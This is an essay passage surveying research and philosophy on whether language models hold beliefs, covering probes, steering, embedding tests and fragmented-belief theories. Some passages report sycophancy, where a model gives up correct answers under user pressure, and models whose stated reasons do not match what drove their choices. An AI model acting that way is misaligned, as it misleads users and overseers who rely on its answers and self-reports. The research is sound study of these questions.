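In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned the interpretationist idea into a measurement. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They used 16 separate prompts for each case, three to ask how likely something was and 13 to ask for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to vote a player out. If a model acts on a belief, its degree of belief, a single number z between 0 and 1, should predict all 16 answers.

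For the yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln[z / (1 − z)] and β is positive. A stronger belief then always makes "yes" more likely, and β sets how sharply. With the invented values α = 2.77 and β = 4, a model says "yes" 6% of the time when z is 0.2, 50% of the time when z is a third, and 94% of the time when z is 0.5.

The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put outcomes in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

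Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might be told to say "yes" if the probability was above one third, told that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. In all three versions, the model should say "yes" when the probability is above one third. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would take the bet, but the strongest models showed hardly any such effect.

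For decisions of this kind, the results are good evidence of belief as interpretationists understand it, but weaker evidence of an internal state. Sixteen separate habits that all responded to the same details about a patient could produce a similar pattern. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

None of the 16 prompts tests negation or presupposition, but the method would suit both. A researcher could estimate z from plain questions about a fact, then check whether z predicts the answers to negated questions and questions with presuppositions.

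### Criteria for an internal belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to varying degrees. The table shows how much embedding tests contribute to assessing each one.

| Criterion | What it requires | What embedding tests contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about facts the model should know | Little, because researchers choose well-known facts in advance |
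| Coherence | It obeys logic and probability, stays the same under rewording, and extends to combinations such as "A and B" | Most, because negation, modals and conditionals test it directly |
| Uniformity | One method of reading it works across subjects | Some, if a single probe has to work on cities, numbers and medicine |
| Use | The model draws on it, as a believer would, to decide what to write | Some, because answers show that information has an effect but not which internal state carries it |

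Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy because beliefs are supposed to explain why models succeed at so many tasks. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where the interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. But accuracy isn't enough, because a probe can score well by tracking something other than truth, as the failures on negated sentences showed. Researchers can label only uncontroversial claims, and the true ones among those are also the ones scientists accept, so a probe could be tracking acceptance instead.

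Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answer. Although nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, a model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. But coherence alone can't identify belief either, as the problems with contrast-consistent search showed.

Uniformity is required partly for convenience. A model that represented truth differently for each subject might still track it, but researchers couldn't use what they had learned from testing it on cities to find out what it believed about medicine.

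To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation. Behaviour is generally hard to interpret, however, because it depends on goals as well as beliefs. An honest speaker and a deceiver benefit equally from true beliefs but say different things.

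The presupposition half of an embedding test checks whether a belief lasts as the model reads more text, which doesn't fit neatly under any of the four criteria. Coherence between sentences doesn't cover it, because "Tom didn't find out that Sydney is the capital" is not a rewording or a negation of "Canberra is the capital". Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that requiring some stability of this sort within a conversation may be reasonable, but they leave it out of their criteria until researchers can measure it better.

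*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied the criteria with linear probes. Large models distinguished true from false claims well, and steering their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior. Training the probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to the models on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which counts a state as a belief if it plays a few basic roles in the system.

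The evidence for belief is therefore weakest on the criterion that embedding tests address most directly. The result for the use criterion is also ambiguous, because steering might change a model's answers either by changing what the model takes to be true or by making it more inclined to say "true" regardless of the claim.

### The case for belief

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that nearly every theory of belief combines internal representations with dispositions to act, and they assess the two separately. One of their main examples of internal representation comes from Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Although the model received no description of the board or the rules, probes trained on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited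 the activations to change the represented state of a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board.

The editing result is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because the probe might have computed the board from traces of the moves. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, since the researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of training and the model did equally well on those. Some later work suggests that the model chooses moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein take such findings to mean that a model's representations may be complicated and depend heavily on context.

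Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about action less conclusive. Coding agents, which write, test and revise software over many steps, seem to act on beliefs about the current state of the code. But users set the agents' goals, each session usually starts without any memory of the last, and their behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models represent the world, but leave open whether they have the stable dispositions that belief also requires. Embedding tests measure one form of instability, the tendency of small changes in a prompt to alter a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the case for belief.

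### Playing a role or reproducing patterns

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing characters. This lets people use ordinary psychological words for the character without ascribing to the model human characteristics that it lacks. Shanahan summarizes this work in *Large Language Models*, where he adds that a model may play many roles at once and recommends caution about the word "belief". He doesn't think the obstacles to using the word literally are permanent, and expects that overcoming them would gradually make more literal uses legitimate.

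On this view, passing the Canberra test could show only that the character is consistent. A model playing a well-informed assistant will name Canberra after every carrier, because such an assistant would, but the same model playing a confused tourist may name Sydney just as consistently.

One reply to the role-play view is that an actor without a script can't convincingly play a geographer without knowing some geography. Likewise, the model must have the information about Canberra somewhere and use it differently when playing the assistant and the tourist. This is a good argument that the model stores the information, but someone who holds the role-play view can accept it and still deny that the information is the model's own belief, since what the model says depends on the part it is playing.

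Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two other replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the model may have a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. A probe could help decide between these. If a new role creates a new agent, the probe's reading of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" should change with the role, but if the model is only saying what the user wants to hear, the reading should stay the same while the answers change.

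Another objection is that models merely reproduce patterns of text. A model learns by predicting the next word, and critics infer that it doesn't need to understand what the words mean. Emily Bender and colleagues called such systems "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Shanahan's similar argument that a bare model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction".

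Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Natural selection favours reproduction, not true beliefs, yet people form many true beliefs because these are useful. Similarly, representing some physics would help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, also deny that a simple training objective implies mere memorisation. These replies defeat the argument from training, but they leave open whether any particular model has beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge.

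### From failure to no belief

A model that agrees with contradictory claims in different conversations may still have beliefs, although people who think models are only parrots often cite this inconsistency. If it ruled out belief, people wouldn't have beliefs either. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options mentioned lives saved, 72% of participants chose a programme that would certainly save 200. When the options mentioned deaths, only 22% chose the same programme, under which 400 would die. The experiment measured choices rather than beliefs, but nobody concludes from it that the participants didn't believe that 600 minus 200 is 400.

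Theories of fragmented belief explain how someone can be inconsistent and still have beliefs. In 1982, David Lewis wrote that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These claims can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs had been in separate fragments, which guided him in different situations.

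Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo developed this idea in 2021 by asking which information is available to a person for which tasks. Someone may be unable to think of an English word that ends in "mt", but agree at once that "dreamt" is one. Similarly, a model might have the fact about Canberra available when it answers a direct question, but not when it has to notice that a question assumes something false.

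Fragmentation makes a failed test much weaker evidence that a model lacks a belief, but if a researcher could add a new fragment after every failure, no result would ever count against belief. To be informative, the theory has to predict results in advance. For example, if a model can use its knowledge that Canberra is Australia's capital to answer direct questions but not loaded ones, the same split should appear with the capital of Canada and with triggers that the researcher hasn't tried yet. Another test would put the model's conflicting answers side by side. Once Lewis brought his three beliefs together, he revised them and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. A model behaves as Lewis did if it resolves the conflict in favour of Canberra whichever answer comes first.

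A model can also fail these tests for a reason that doesn't affect its beliefs. If it misprocesses "not" in a regular way, it can answer every negated question wrongly, but an observer who knows its beliefs and how it processes "not" could predict every answer. An interpretationist could therefore still attribute those beliefs to it.

A model that gives way to a user is a similar case. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering Google's Gemma 3 along a truthful direction made it more accurate both before and after a user challenged it, but did little to stop it from changing its answers under pressure. Steering along a separate direction for sycophancy reduced these changes, with little effect on accuracy. So a model may give way because of a process that is largely separate from how it represents truth. The result is mixed for Herrmann and Levinstein's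 criterion of use, because the truthful direction influences the model's answers but does little to keep them from changing under pressure, which a firm belief should do.

A model may also give two different answers because it formed different beliefs in separate runs. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for the same case depended on which reasoning it had just written. This matters more for uncertain questions than for those that need no working out, such as the capital of Australia. Researchers who let a model reason first should ask the plain and embedded questions after the same piece of reasoning, or they may mistake a difference between runs for an effect of the wording.

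Failing these tests is stronger evidence that a model lacks a belief when the failures have no pattern. Suppose a model's answers about Canberra vary across simple rewordings as well as under negation, no single degree of belief predicts them, and changing the model's internal representation of the claim has no consistent effect on them. The model would then lack the belief according to the dispositional, interpretationist and representational accounts.

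### From success to belief

Passing a test is the weakest evidence of belief when the model only has to judge someone else's words. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives the example "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." Capable models answer "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the world. They need no view of their own to do this, because the cup is imaginary and the prompt supplies both colours. Similarly, a model could pass the linguists' test just by learning how people use words like "discovered".

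The Canberra test is harder to pass in this way, because the right answer isn't in the prompt when the carrier mentions only Sydney. A model that still names Canberra must have learned something about Australia as well as about presuppositions. Whether this information amounts to a belief remains in dispute.

Friedman and Duede point out that the state such a test detects might not be belief but what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means treating a claim as a basis for action without necessarily believing it. A lawyer, for instance, may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance can change with what is practically at stake. A test that varies only the grammar can't distinguish the two. Friedman and Duede argue that present probes can't either, because both states would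 influence a model's output and be fairly coherent.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal belief states are highly plastic and that outside cues can easily shift them. Such a shift may be appropriate for a believer if the cue is evidence, but if the cue only changes the task or the role, the state looks more like acceptance than belief.

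A model may also pass because it recognises the test. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a classic task in which someone finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes that it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5 could solve the original version, but when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often still answered as if the person had been fooled. Its earlier success was therefore poor evidence that it could work out what people believe. The failure is also hard to interpret, because other researchers found that spelling out what a transparent bag lets people see removed many of the errors. The models may have lacked knowledge about bags rather than an understanding of belief.

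Consistency scores have a similar weakness. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that further training on code and mathematics made models' beliefs more consistent by its measure but also increased their logical failures. It concludes that belief consistency and superficial consistency aren't necessarily linked. Relying on a single score could therefore lead a researcher to overestimate or underestimate how settled a model's beliefs are.

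### Evidence that would strengthen either inference

Causal intervention would help most with the representational account, especially when combined with an embedding test. Suppose researchers find a model's representation of the claim that Canberra is Australia's capital and alter it so that the model takes Sydney to be the capital instead. The table compares the results to expect if they have changed a belief with those to expect if they have only made the model more likely to say "no".

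| Prompt | Before the change | Belief changed | Only more likely to say "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" | Yes | No | No |
| "Is it false that Canberra is the capital?" | No | Yes | No |
| "Is Ottawa the capital of Canada?" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Did Tom find out that Sydney is the capital?" | Corrects the user | Accepts the assumption | Corrects the user |
| "Book me a hotel in Australia's capital." | Books in Canberra | Books in Sydney | Books in Canberra |

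Only the prompts other than the plain question can distinguish the two explanations. If one intervention changed all the answers about Australia in the expected way and left the answers about Canada unchanged, a single state would be guiding the model's behaviour across different wordings and tasks. If it changed only some of the answers about Australia, the model might have stored the fact in several places, which would be evidence of a fragmented belief. If researchers searched thoroughly and found no state that affected more than one kind of answer, the case for a unified internal belief would be much weaker.

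The hotel booking also tests whether a model uses a belief when it acts, as researchers have already done with implanted facts. A model that says Canberra is the capital but books the hotel in Sydney hasn't shown that it uses the belief it reports. Actions are useful evidence because a model's account of itself may be wrong. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options and say which feature had mattered most. The choices were regular enough to predict, but the models' stated reasons only partly matched what drove those choices.

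To separate belief from acceptance, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes independently. They could ask for Australia's capital in a quiz, in a short story and while booking a flight that the user can't change, without giving the model any new information about the country. Separately, they could keep the task the same and add a credible report that the government had moved the capital. A model that believes Canberra is the capital should rely on that in both the quiz and the booking, whatever its characters say in the story, and should reconsider when it reads the report. Friedman and Duede also recommend varying the model's tools and the conversation so far, because both are part of the setting in which it acts.
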